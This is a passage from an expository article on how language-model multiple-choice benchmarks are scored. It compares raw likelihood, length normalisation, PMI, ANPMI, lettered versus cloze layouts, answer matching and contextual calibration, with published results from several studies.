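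PMI kept its advantage on average across prompts, but the choice of prompt often mattered more than the scoring rule. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts on SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify film reviews as positive or negative. PMI had the highest average accuracy at every model size. For the largest GPT-3, it raised the average from 72.5% to 74.8%, while the standard deviation across prompts was about 14 to 16 points under either rule. In a smaller experiment with four worked examples in the prompt, PMI mostly stayed ahead, although the raw score did better for two models on SST-2.

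### COPA Flipped

These results show that PMI is often more accurate than the other methods, but they don't show that surface-form competition held those methods back. To test that, Holtzman and colleagues built a second version of COPA. Each COPA question gives an event and two candidate causes or effects. The researchers put the options first, switched "because" to "so" or the reverse, and had the model score the event that both options shared. This reversal, the same as in the bar example, stops an option's paraphrases from taking its probability.

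On COPA Flipped, the raw score, the length-normalised score and PMI had identical accuracy at every model size. The researchers infer that all three work equally well without surface-form competition, and that this competition was the main reason the raw and length-normalised scores had been less accurate than PMI.

The three methods would have tied on the flipped version whatever the reason for PMI's advantage on the original COPA, even if it came entirely from correcting for length. In the flipped version, every option is scored on the same string. That string has one length and one baseline probability, so dividing by the length or subtracting the baseline cannot change which option wins.

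The accuracy at which the methods tie is more informative. If competition had been lowering raw accuracy, flipping the questions to remove it should have raised raw accuracy to roughly PMI's level on the original questions. Raw accuracy rose at four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same at one and fell at three. For the largest model, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, whereas PMI had reached 89.2% on the original questions. Averaged over the eight sizes, flipping raised raw accuracy from 71.9% to 72.7%, about a quarter of the gain from using PMI on the original questions, which averaged 74.8%.

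Holtzman and colleagues point out that the original sentences are more natural than the flipped ones. Awkward phrasing could have lowered every score on the flipped test and hidden a real benefit. Even a clear rise in scores would have been ambiguous, because flipping a question removes the effects of the option's length and general frequency as well as those of its paraphrases. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly argue that higher accuracy in this line of work can have several causes, so it is hard to know whether a method has reduced surface-form competition without measuring that competition directly.

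An evaluator with a new test and no answer key yet has to predict whether PMI will help, and that prediction depends on why PMI works. If paraphrases are the problem, PMI should help wherever the right answer has many of them. If PMI instead helps because wrong options tend to be more probable strings, the benefit depends on how the test's writers came up with those options.

### When the prior was evidence

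PMI did not consistently outperform the other methods on three datasets, and a different method did best on each. On HellaSwag, where the wrong endings are machine-written and often odd in themselves, length normalisation did best by a wide margin. Better models can reject more of these odd endings without the passage, so the accuracy of the baseline, which omits the passage, rose from 27.1% for the smallest GPT-2, barely above guessing, to 43.5% for the largest GPT-3. Over the same range, PMI went from half a point above the raw score to 4.1 points below it.

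Those 4.1 points are a small part of the 23.7 by which PMI trails length normalisation on HellaSwag. The raw score was already almost 20 points behind, so most of the gap comes from whatever length normalisation fixes and PMI does not. PMI may also have used a poor baseline. The paper's list of prompts marks a domain string for most of its tests but none for HellaSwag, which suggests that the researchers may have used the unconditional probability they had rejected elsewhere.

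ARC-Easy is a cleaner case. ARC consists of school science questions that were sorted using two simple programs, one that searched for matching text and one that counted which words occur together. Questions that both programs got wrong went into ARC-Challenge, and the rest went into ARC-Easy. With the same model, subject and domain string, PMI lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy by 10.2 points on ARC-Easy and raised it by 5.3 points on ARC-Challenge. The raw score was the best method on ARC-Easy at all eight model sizes.

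Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the easy questions favour likely phrases, having found many stock answers among them, such as "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air" for how clouds form. Textbooks repeat such sentences because they are true, which makes them probable even without the question. Subtracting the prior removes the advantage these answers get from the model having learned them.

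BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, shows a different kind of failure. Always giving the more common answer scores 62.2%, and only the largest model beat that, with 62.5% for the raw score and 64.0% for PMI. At six of the eight model sizes, the best method was the baseline alone, which gives the same answer to every question and happened to give the more common one. At the other two sizes it gave the less common answer and scored 37.8%. The questions were too hard for these models, so any scoring rule had little signal to recover.

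OpenAI's researchers had found similarly uneven results a year earlier. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes a version of PMI that uses "Answer: " or "A: " as the baseline text for every task. The team compared scoring rules on development sets, which are labelled questions kept separate from the final test. They used PMI only where it improved results, which was on ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, a reading test taken from English exams in China. For most other multiple-choice tasks, they averaged the log-likelihood per token. Wiegreffe and colleagues count 5 of 17 datasets where PMI was used and note that this is hard to reconcile with the much higher success rate reported in 2021.

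The five are probably OpenBookQA and the two halves each of ARC and RACE. If so, the two teams' results differ on individual tests as well as in total. In Holtzman and colleagues' results for the largest GPT-3, PMI was 3.7 points worse than length normalisation on ARC-Easy and slightly worse on the middle-school half of RACE. The teams used different prompts and baseline strings, and OpenAI also tested with worked examples, so each result could be right for its own setup. A gain from PMI with one prompt may not carry over to another prompt for the same test.

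Kumar objects to choosing the rule on a development set, because an evaluation that claims to use no labelled examples should not need them to pick its scoring method. This is a fair criticism of the claim, but of these procedures, only checking against labelled questions could have shown an evaluator that PMI was a poor choice for HellaSwag.

Later evaluations came to use the correction only narrowly. In one comparison, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) followed GPT-3's setup, dividing by the unconditional probability on OpenBookQA and normalising other multi-token answers by length. PMI had added almost 25 points to the raw score on OpenBookQA. Once published results for a test rely on a correction, developers who want comparable numbers have to apply it too, whether or not they accept the reasoning behind it.

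### The same accuracy from different questions

Kumar derives a scaled version of the same subtraction, called answer-level calibration, from the requirement that every option should have the same score after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". Language model training does not ensure this, so the subtraction is meant to remove any preference unrelated to the question. This argument does not rely on surface-form competition.

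Given that aim, it makes sense to look beyond overall accuracy. Kumar separated two groups of questions. When the model scored the options without the question, the right answer was the most probable option in one group and the least probable in the other. The table shows the percentage of each group that GPT-2 XL answered correctly. "Scaled" is one of Kumar's two versions of the method.

| Test and score | Right answer most probable beforehand | Right answer least probable beforehand | All questions |
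|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, raw | 94.3 | 26.8 | 70.7 |
| PIQA, full subtraction | 54.2 | 70.6 | 60.0 |
| PIQA, scaled | 81.0 | 51.8 | 70.8 |
| ARC-Easy, raw | 83.1 | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Easy, full subtraction | 36.6 | 73.4 | 53.3 |
| ARC-Easy, scaled | 55.7 | 54.1 | 56.5 |

On PIQA, the raw and scaled scores have almost the same overall accuracy (70.7% and 70.8%), but they get different questions right. The raw score is nearly always right when the prior favors the correct answer and usually wrong when it doesn't. It does well overall because the prior favors the correct answer on 1,195 of the 1,838 questions. The scaled score loses some of those questions and gains others where the prior favors the wrong answer, so the overall accuracies hide the effect of the correction.

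Full subtraction overcorrects on both tests. If the two groups are equally hard, a score unaffected by the prior should do about equally well in both. But the model does much better when the right answer is the unlikely option, which means that the method now favours unlikely options. On ARC-Easy, the scaled version nearly closes the gap, with accuracies of 55.7% and 54.1%, but lowers overall accuracy by 1.8 points.

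Subtracting the prior also corrects for length to some extent, since a long answer is improbable both with and without the question. On CommonsenseQA, raw scoring picked the right answer 51.6% of the time when it was the shortest option and 25.2% when it was the longest. Averaging per token reversed the pattern, with 17.8% for the shortest and 55.3% for the longest. The scaled method scored 38.5% and 49.6%, a smaller gap than under either other rule.

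The scaling also made the method more dependable across models. Averaged over five versions of GPT-2, full subtraction gained 8.1 points over the raw score on CommonsenseQA but lost 9.4 on PIQA and 6.6 on MCTACO, the test about the timing of events. Scaled subtraction gained 10.4 on CommonsenseQA and 2.9 on MCTACO but lost 0.9 on PIQA.

### Dividing by the prior

Cho, So and Lee (2025) go further in *ANPMI*. They set two conditions for a score that measures whether a model has understood the question. Every option should score the same when no question is given, and every option should be able to reach the same maximum when one is.

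PMI meets the first condition but not the second. A probability cannot exceed one, so an answer's PMI cannot exceed −log P(y). An option with a prior of 0.1 can gain at most 2.3, even if the question makes the model certain of it. An option with a prior of one in a million can gain up to 13.8. Common answers therefore have a low ceiling, and a rare wrong answer can overtake a common right one. ANPMI, which the researchers later renamed NPSQ, divides the gain by its maximum:

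ANPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / −log P(y) = 1 − log P(y | x) / log P(y)

ANPMI is 1 when the question makes the answer certain, 0 when it leaves the answer's probability unchanged, and negative when it lowers that probability. In the bath example, PMI ranked "coffee cup" above "whirlpool bath" because the cup had a very low prior probability. ANPMI narrowly ranks the bath first, with a score of 0.36, compared with 0.33 for the cup and 0.10 for the puddle.

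The right-hand form of the equation also shows how ANPMI is related to length normalisation. Both divide an answer's log-likelihood, but length normalisation divides it by the number of characters or tokens, while ANPMI divides it by a measure of how improbable the answer was beforehand. If every token were equally improbable in the baseline, the two would rank options identically.

Cho and colleagues first measured how much the prior matters. For each question, they took the two options with the highest raw scores and split the winner's lead into a difference in prior and a difference in PMI. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in prior was the larger part on 71.8% of PIQA questions and 65.3% of HellaSwag questions, but only 16.5% on SciQ, a science test with a supporting passage for each question. They treat a high share as a sign that the question had little influence,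 but it could equally mean that the question favoured the same option as the prior, only less strongly.

Another experiment added "Hi" to the options of every question. This changed about 95% of the models' answers on HellaSwag, compared with 19% to 25% on ARC-Easy and around 1% to 2% on SciQ. The HellaSwag result clearly shows how badly raw scores compare options of different lengths, because the other options are whole clauses. Evaluators usually normalise HellaSwag scores by length for this reason. The result reveals less about comprehension, since even a model that understood the passage perfectly would assign a lower probability to the exact wording of most correct endings than to "Hi".

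The next table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on five tests. The "no question" column gives the length-normalised score when the model sees only the options.

| Test | No question | Raw | Length-normalised | PMI | ANPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 54.7 | 59.1 | 79.3 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| PIQA | 71.8 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 68.6 | 77.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 33.8 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 68.1 | 81.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.8 | 51.3 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 57.9 |
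| RACE | 29.0 | 44.3 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 48.1 |

ANPMI recovers most of what PMI loses on ARC-Easy and PIQA. The split between the halves of ARC persists in a model several years newer than GPT-3, where plain PMI scores 13.6 points below raw probability on ARC-Easy and 4.1 points above it on ARC-Challenge. The other two models in the study, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, also scored lower with PMI than with raw probability on ARC-Easy.

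Cho and colleagues present the "no question" results as support for their measure. Length-normalised scoring gets more than half of HellaSwag right without the passage, whereas PMI and ANPMI do not. As with COPA Flipped, the arithmetic guarantees this. Without a question, PMI and ANPMI are both zero for every option, so the program picks the first one listed. On SciQ this gives an accuracy of 0%, because the right answer is always listed last.

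Their baseline is also the unconditional one that Holtzman and colleagues had abandoned, and it causes a problem on MMLU, a broad knowledge test in the lettered layout. With nothing before it, "A" is the most probable of the four letters, presumably because English text so often begins with the word "A". That has little to do with any preference for option A after a question. Subtracting this prior made Llama choose A only 12.4% of the time, although A is correct for 23% of the questions. ANPMI raised the share to 18.0%. Accuracy barely changed, at 67.7% for the raw score, 66.3% for PMI and 67.8% for ANPMI, but it would have been more sensible to measure the preference after a domain string such as "Answer:".

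### Correctness or dependence on the question

Holtzman and colleagues judged scoring rules by accuracy, so a better rule was one that found more of the right answers a model already favours. Cho and colleagues abandon that standard. They write that ANPMI need not raise scores, because the biases it removes sometimes help a model choose correctly after misreading the prompt. On that view, ANPMI's 73.7% on HellaSwag is a better measurement than the 79.3% from length normalisation, because some of the correct answers in the 79.3% result from those biases.

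A lower score could also come from a worse measurement. Cho and colleagues support their choice with the two conditions and a pair of worked examples, but they give no independent evidence of which questions the models understood. The 5.6 points between the two HellaSwag figures could therefore be guesses that ANPMI rightly excluded or correct judgements that it failed to count.

Some of what the prior contains is what a test is meant to measure. One PIQA question, reprinted in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, asks how to apply sealant to wood. The two options differ only in whether to use a brush to "brush on" or "drip on" the sealant. A reader can reject the second without seeing the question, since nobody uses a brush that way. But this is the kind of practical knowledge about everyday tasks that PIQA sets out to test. PMI subtracts the model's preference for the sensible wording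 along with any preference for common words, which may partly explain why it does so badly on PIQA.

The subtraction can also distort comparisons between models. A model that has learned more will often assign true statements a higher prior, so adding the question raises their probability less. On HellaSwag, the largest GPT-3 beat the smallest GPT-2 by 29.0 points on the raw score and by 24.4 with PMI. Part of what the larger model had learned was to assign strange sentences a low probability, which PMI does not reward.

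Cho and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't suit every purpose. For ToxiGen, which tests whether models avoid harmful text whatever the prompt, they recommend considering the raw probability, because the evaluator wants to detect a tendency to produce such text unprompted. They also leave one problem unsolved. If a correct answer is already very probable without the question, a model can understand the question fully and still barely change the answer's probability, and ANPMI will score the model as if it had not understood.

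Test writers can check more directly whether a model's answer depends on the question by writing pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different right answers. A model that ignores the question will pick the same option both times, however probable that option is, and get only one right. If evaluators give credit only when both answers are right, the model will get none. This method works with raw scores and needs no baseline, but it requires new questions, whereas PMI and ANPMI can be applied to existing tests.

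## The case for constraining the answer instead of correcting the score

PMI adjusts the score and leaves the prompt unchanged. An evaluator can instead list the answer options in the prompt. If "whirlpool bath" is listed, a model that favours a bath is more likely to use that phrase, and less probability goes to "bathtub". Scoring only the letter that labels each option constrains the answer further, because every option is then one token long and a letter has hardly any paraphrases. On this view, a low probability for the right answer means that the prompt did not make the task clear, and a better prompt makes PMI's subtraction unnecessary.

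Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out how to measure whether a prompt achieves this, then tested whether achieving it makes models more accurate. It improved accuracy in the strongest models they tested but made some weaker ones much less accurate.

### A limit on what paraphrases can change

Evaluators can't measure surface-form competition directly without a complete list of paraphrases, but they can easily calculate an upper bound on the paraphrases' total probability. If M is the sum of P(y | x) over all the listed options y, then everything else the model might have written has a total probability of 1 − M, so the paraphrases can account for at most that much.

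Suppose a is the option with the highest probability and b is the runner-up. The worst case for a is that the whole remainder consists of paraphrases of b. Crediting them to b would raise it to P(b | x) + 1 − M, while a would stay at P(a | x). Competition therefore cannot have changed the choice if

1 − M < P(a | x) − P(b | x)

The other options start below b, so they cannot overtake a either.

In Wiegreffe and colleagues' example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to other ways of saying "puddle", their combined probability with "puddle" would be 0.45, still below 0.55. If "whirlpool bath" had 0.45 instead, the remainder would be 0.20 and the combined probability could be as high as 0.55, so the test would be inconclusive.

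An inconclusive result doesn't show that there is competition, because the remaining probability may belong to continuations unrelated to any option. In the cloze layout, the test is nearly always inconclusive. For example, the invented figures for the bath, the puddle and the coffee cup add up to only 0.041, which leaves a remainder of 0.959, while the top two are 0.015 apart.

A conclusive result rules out only competition. For example, a model that assigned a probability of 0.97 to the letter A on every question would pass the test every time.

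The reasoning also assumes that M cannot exceed one, which is true if no option is the beginning of another, as "2" is of "200". At most 24 of the 1,140 MMLU questions that Wiegreffe and colleagues used have options that overlap this way.

### What happened when the options were listed

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models. OPT 30B and two sizes of GPT-3, curie and davinci, were base models, trained only to predict the next token. FLAN-T5 XXL and davinci-instruct-beta had been further trained to follow instructions, and text-davinci-003 was among the strongest models available at the time. The researchers gave each model questions from OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU in the cloze, hybrid and lettered layouts, with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 worked examples in the prompt.

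The table shows the results on MMLU with one worked example, in percent. Guessing would get 25% of the questions right.

| Model | M, cloze | M, lettered | Raw accuracy, cloze | PMI accuracy, cloze | Raw accuracy, lettered | PMI accuracy, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.5 | 97.9 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3 curie | 2.6 | 98.5 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 26.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.4 | 98.7 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 41.2 | 28.8 |
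| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4 | 97.6 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 30.1 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4 | 99.4 | 34.2 | 39.9 | 54.3 | 38.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 65.3 | 52.9 |

Listing the options raised M as intended, from under 5% to nearly 100% for every model. With two worked examples and lettered options, the bound ruled out any effect of competition on at least 95% of questions in all three datasets for the three models with further training. In the cloze layout, it never ruled out an effect for more than a fifth of the questions.

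Accuracy rose by about 20 points for FLAN-T5 and 18 for text-davinci-003, but OPT and curie fell to near chance. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, OPT dropped from 57.4% to 18.4%. When OPT was given eight worked examples on MMLU, the bound excluded competition on 88.6% of the questions, but the model answered only 25.9% correctly because it had learned to reply with a letter without learning which one to pick.

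Wiegreffe and colleagues helped to explain this by showing the models the options without the question, which raised average M on MMLU from zero to 67%. Adding the question raised M by only about 3 points on average, but accuracy by about 12. M therefore mostly measures whether the model has recognised the permitted answers, while the model's knowledge of the subject affects how it divides the probability among them.

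The rank correlation between M and accuracy across prompts differed by model. For OPT, it was −0.84 on MMLU, −0.91 on CommonsenseQA and −0.42 on OpenBookQA, and curie's correlations were similar. FLAN-T5 had a correlation of 1.00 on all three, and text-davinci-003 had between 0.86 and 1.00. Davinci and davinci-instruct-beta had positive correlations on MMLU and OpenBookQA but about −0.6 on CommonsenseQA. M varies mainly with the layout, so the correlation largely reflects whether the model does better with the options listed, and doesn't show that a higher M helps or harms the model. Adding worked examples also raised M but barely changed accuracy.

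In the cloze layout, where the prompt doesn't list the options, PMI beat the raw score in 88 of the 90 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples. With lettered options on MMLU, it lowered FLAN-T5's accuracy by 16 points and text-davinci-003's by 12. It did little harm to text-davinci-003 on OpenBookQA and sometimes helped slightly.

Some of the damage may come from the baseline. For lettered options, the baseline text was "Answer:", with no list of options or worked examples, even when the scored prompt had both. This baseline can miss preferences that arise only when the prompt lists the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried a baseline that included the options, but it did worse. One possible reason is that a strong model can sometimes guess the right option from the list alone, so the baseline contains information about the correct answer.

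They advise evaluators to leave the options out and use PMI for base models, and to letter the options and use the raw score for instruction-tuned ones. The advice for instruction-tuned models doesn't fit davinci-instruct-beta, which did best in the cloze layout with PMI on all three datasets, whatever the number of examples. On CommonsenseQA with eight examples, it scored 74.3% with that setup, against 54.9% with lettered options. The best setup seems to depend on whether a model can use a list of options, and instruction tuning is only a rough guide to that.

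### One benchmark name, several tests

Published scores aren't comparable when developers choose different layouts. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, collects scores that different sources reported for the same model on the same test. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama-3 8B on ARC-Challenge, while a public leaderboard reported about 60% (*OLMES* gives 60.2% in one place and 59.2% in another). Both used 25 worked examples, but Meta lettered the options and the leaderboard used the cloze layout.

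Llama-3 8B was less than a point ahead of the older and larger Llama-2 13B on that leaderboard, but 11 points ahead in Meta's figures. The difference can be reversed for weaker models. Falcon-7B scored 51.6% on OpenBookQA with PMI and 26.0% with lettered options, about what guessing would achieve.

For strong models, the cloze layout can greatly understate their ability. Gu and colleagues found that Llama-3 70B got 31% of ARC-Challenge wrong in that layout, but only 6.3% wrong when it answered with a letter. Most of the weaker models in their comparison scored near chance with letters, so only the cloze scores could distinguish them. They also tracked OLMo-1.7-7B through its training. Its lettered score on MMLU stayed at chance for the first 400 billion tokens or so, then overtook its cloze score. A developer who looked only at the lettered score would have seen no progress during that time,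 even though the model was learning the material.

The OLMES standard has evaluators run both layouts and report the higher score. In the cloze layout, it uses PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Of four scoring rules, PMI was the best for 67%, 53% and 100% of the 15 models on those benchmarks, respectively, and for none on ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and PIQA. Taking the higher score keeps an unsuitable layout from putting a model at a disadvantage, but it can mean comparing results from two different tests. Llama-2 7B's reported ARC-Challenge score of 54.2% comes from the cloze layout, while Llama-2 13B's 67.3% comes from answering with letters. Some of that gap may reflect the larger model's ability to handle letters rather than its knowledge of science.

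The better layout also depends on the test. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two layouts on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, without worked examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Test | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 |
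| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Models score higher with lettered options on tests that ask questions, some of which make no sense without the list ("Which of the following…"). They score higher with the cloze layout when the options continue a passage or complete a sentence, which is closer to what models do in training. Worked examples reduced these differences, but even with ten examples, models often scored lower in the layout that didn't suit the test.

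Lee and colleagues averaged the cloze scores per token and did not test PMI, which Gu and colleagues preferred for three of the five tests where letters scored higher. PMI might have narrowed those gaps, but they were 30 points or more and would be hard to close.

Lettered options can also introduce a new confound, because models tend to prefer certain letters or positions. This matters most when the preference differs between the models under comparison. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied what happens when a developer compresses a small model by storing its weights in 4 bits each. They gave SmolLM2-1.7B 2,000 questions that each pair a correct answer with a made-up one. The model, the questions and the compression were always the same, but the measured effect on accuracy ranged from a clear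 gain to a large loss:

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy after compression (points) |
|---|---|
| Cloze, averaged by length | +9.8 |
| Cloze, summed | +0.8 |
| Lettered, original order | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of two orders | −7.3 |

Across the eight models, the cloze and lettered estimates of the effect had a correlation of only 0.10. Noise alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.77. Compression had changed which answer position the models preferred, but averaging over the possible option orders did not remove the disagreement between the estimates. Nobody knows the true effect on these questions, so the results can't show which estimate is closest to it.

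### Where likelihood scoring is still in use

Developers now mostly evaluate instruction-tuned models by having them write their answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard method for such models and log-likelihood as a traditional one for base models, which have only had their initial training. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, likewise scores base models by likelihood, adjusted for length in bytes, and has instruction-tuned models generate their answers.

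Likelihood scoring is still useful mainly for base models, which can't be relied on to follow a prompt. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the cloze layout for seven tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. It notes that base models usually need worked examples to reply with an option's letter, whereas the cloze layout works without any.

Developers also need scores that respond to small improvements, since they often choose training data by comparing small models partway through training. Qian and colleagues looked for setups whose scores rise steadily during training, are well above chance and rank models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. For 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, the cloze layout won 76% of its comparisons with other layouts and the lettered layout won 20%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the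 cloze layout won 61% and the lettered layout won 38%.

For the small models, the probability of the right answer was the most informative metric, beating other metrics in 93% of comparisons. This probability can rise long before the right answer overtakes the wrong ones, but accuracy improves only once it does. A single written answer has the same limitation, because a grader can usually mark it only right or wrong.

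PMI had a mixed record in the same study. On the small models, it won 66% of comparisons on separating scores from chance, but only 18% on whether scores rose steadily. On the larger models, its win rate on separation from chance fell to 17%. These criteria reward a clear and stable signal, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a setup can meet them while measuring something narrow.

### Matching free answers to a reference

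Listing the options can give a model clues to the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It got 39% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 10% and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options. These results show that the options contain clues, but not that a model uses them when it can also read the question. Without this training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

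Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options and using a method they call answer matching. The model under test sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses this method to grade predictions, where the reference might be "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model might write "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". The score no longer depends on the probability of any particular wording, so it needs no baseline correction. But it does depend on the matching model's judgment of whether two wordings mean the same thing.

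Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, because a program can check those answers by rule. They had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions and measured how well each form of evaluation agreed with the program, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Evaluation method | Agreement |
|---|---|
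| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model under test judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Model under test picks from listed options | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option, cloze layout | 0.07 |

Answer matching had an advantage in this comparison because the matching models graded the same written solutions as the program did, while the three multiple-choice methods made Qwen2.5-7B answer again in another format. The cloze layout also gave the model no room to work through the problem before answering. The low figures show only that multiple-choice results are a poor guide to whether this model can write a correct solution. The methods may still work for other purposes, such as tracking a base model during training.

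For answers in ordinary language, the researchers had people grade responses from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Recent models that compared each response with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Models that judged without the reference did worse, and the strongest of them made over 80% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. Removing the multiple-choice options also changed the ranking of models and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

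Many existing questions can't be used without their options, either because they don't make sense alone or because they have several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, and those that remained leaned towards science and mathematics. The method also doesn't suit tasks such as translation or summarisation, where no single reference can represent all the good answers.

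The results now depend on the matching model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested several on answers from 36 language models. On MMLU, Qwen-3 14B judged 98.6% of the answers correctly, but the 0.6-billion-parameter version managed only 50.2%. The matching model does not have to be large, since one with 210 million parameters reached 98.5% after training for the task. However, it had an advantage because the same larger model labeled both its training data and the test answers. People who checked a sample of the larger model's labels agreed with 97.5% of them.

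Matching answers by fixed rules takes less compute, but formatting can then confound the scores. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a program to extract and compare answers, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice tests and fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models.

A good matching model can still be wrong if the reference is incomplete. Suppose the question is where someone was born, the reference is "Lyon" and the evaluated model answers "France". A grader that relies on the reference may reject this answer, which is true but less specific. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that graders given only a reference tend to mark down correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several graders doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake.

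A developer could also train a model to exploit the matching model, for instance by giving vague answers or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, so that a model that does well only under answer matching would look suspicious.

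## Does an empty input reveal a model's prior over labels?

Many tests offer the same few labels for every item, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews. If the model is biased towards one label regardless of the review, the bias distorts every score in the same direction, so an evaluator can try to measure it once and remove it from all the scores. Evaluators usually do this by replacing the review with a placeholder such as "N/A" and recording the label probabilities. This measures the bias only if the placeholder itself doesn't make either label more likely.

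### Three label biases

Evaluators often put a few correctly labeled examples in the prompt to show the model what the task is. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3's accuracy was unstable with such prompts. Changing only the order of four examples could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version on SST-2, a film review test, from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced the instability to three biases.

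Majority label bias is a tendency to repeat the most frequent label among the examples. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat the labels nearest the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority label bias. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of a balanced set of reviews negative. Common token bias favours labels that are common in the model's training text. On DBPedia, a test with equal numbers of texts on 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

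These biases mostly shift the probabilities without changing the order of the items. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a probability of "Positive" above 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.68 would have classified 94% of reviews correctly. Finding that cutoff directly requires labelled reviews, but contextual calibration tries to estimate it without them.

### Dividing by the "N/A" probabilities

Let C stand for everything in the prompt except the item to be classified. The evaluator runs the model on C with "N/A" as the item and records the probability of each label. For each real item x, the evaluator then divides every label's probability by the one it had after "N/A" and picks the label with the highest ratio:

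chosen label = argmax over y of P(y | x, C) / P(y | "N/A", C)

If we divide each label's probability by its baseline probability given the input "N/A", every label has a ratio of 1 on "N/A" itself. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the baseline over three inputs: "N/A", a marker for a masked word, and an empty string.

The logarithm of the ratio used in contextual calibration is log P(y | x, C) − log P(y | "N/A", C), which is a PMI score with the "N/A" prompt as its baseline. Contextual calibration also rescales the label probabilities to add up to one, but this multiplies every label's ratio by the same number, so over a fixed set of labels it chooses the same label as PMI with that baseline. Domain-conditional PMI usually uses a short phrase without the worked examples as its baseline, so it does not correct for any bias that the examples cause.

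Suppose the model gives these probabilities (invented figures):

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| After "N/A" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After the test review | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ratio | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Ratio, rescaled to add up to one | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The raw score picks "Positive" because its probability is still above 0.5, but the corrected score picks "Negative" because the review lowered that probability from 0.7 to 0.6. With two labels, the division moves the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7. This helps if the 0.7 came from the prompt or the label words. But if 70% of the reviews are positive and the model has learned this, the correction discards useful information.

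The table shows the results for the largest GPT-3, as percentages of items classified correctly.

| Test | No examples, raw | No examples, calibrated | Four examples, raw | Four examples, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 43.9 | 73.9 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| DBPedia | 22.0 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| CB (entailment) | 30.4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
| SST-2 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
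| RTE (entailment) | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

Calibration also made accuracy on AG News depend less on the choice of examples. Across five random sets of four examples, the standard deviation fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Calibrated accuracy was close to what the best possible division factors, chosen using labelled data, would have achieved. On SST-2 with eight examples, accuracy was already 95.6% before calibration and was 95.3% after.

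### "N/A" has content

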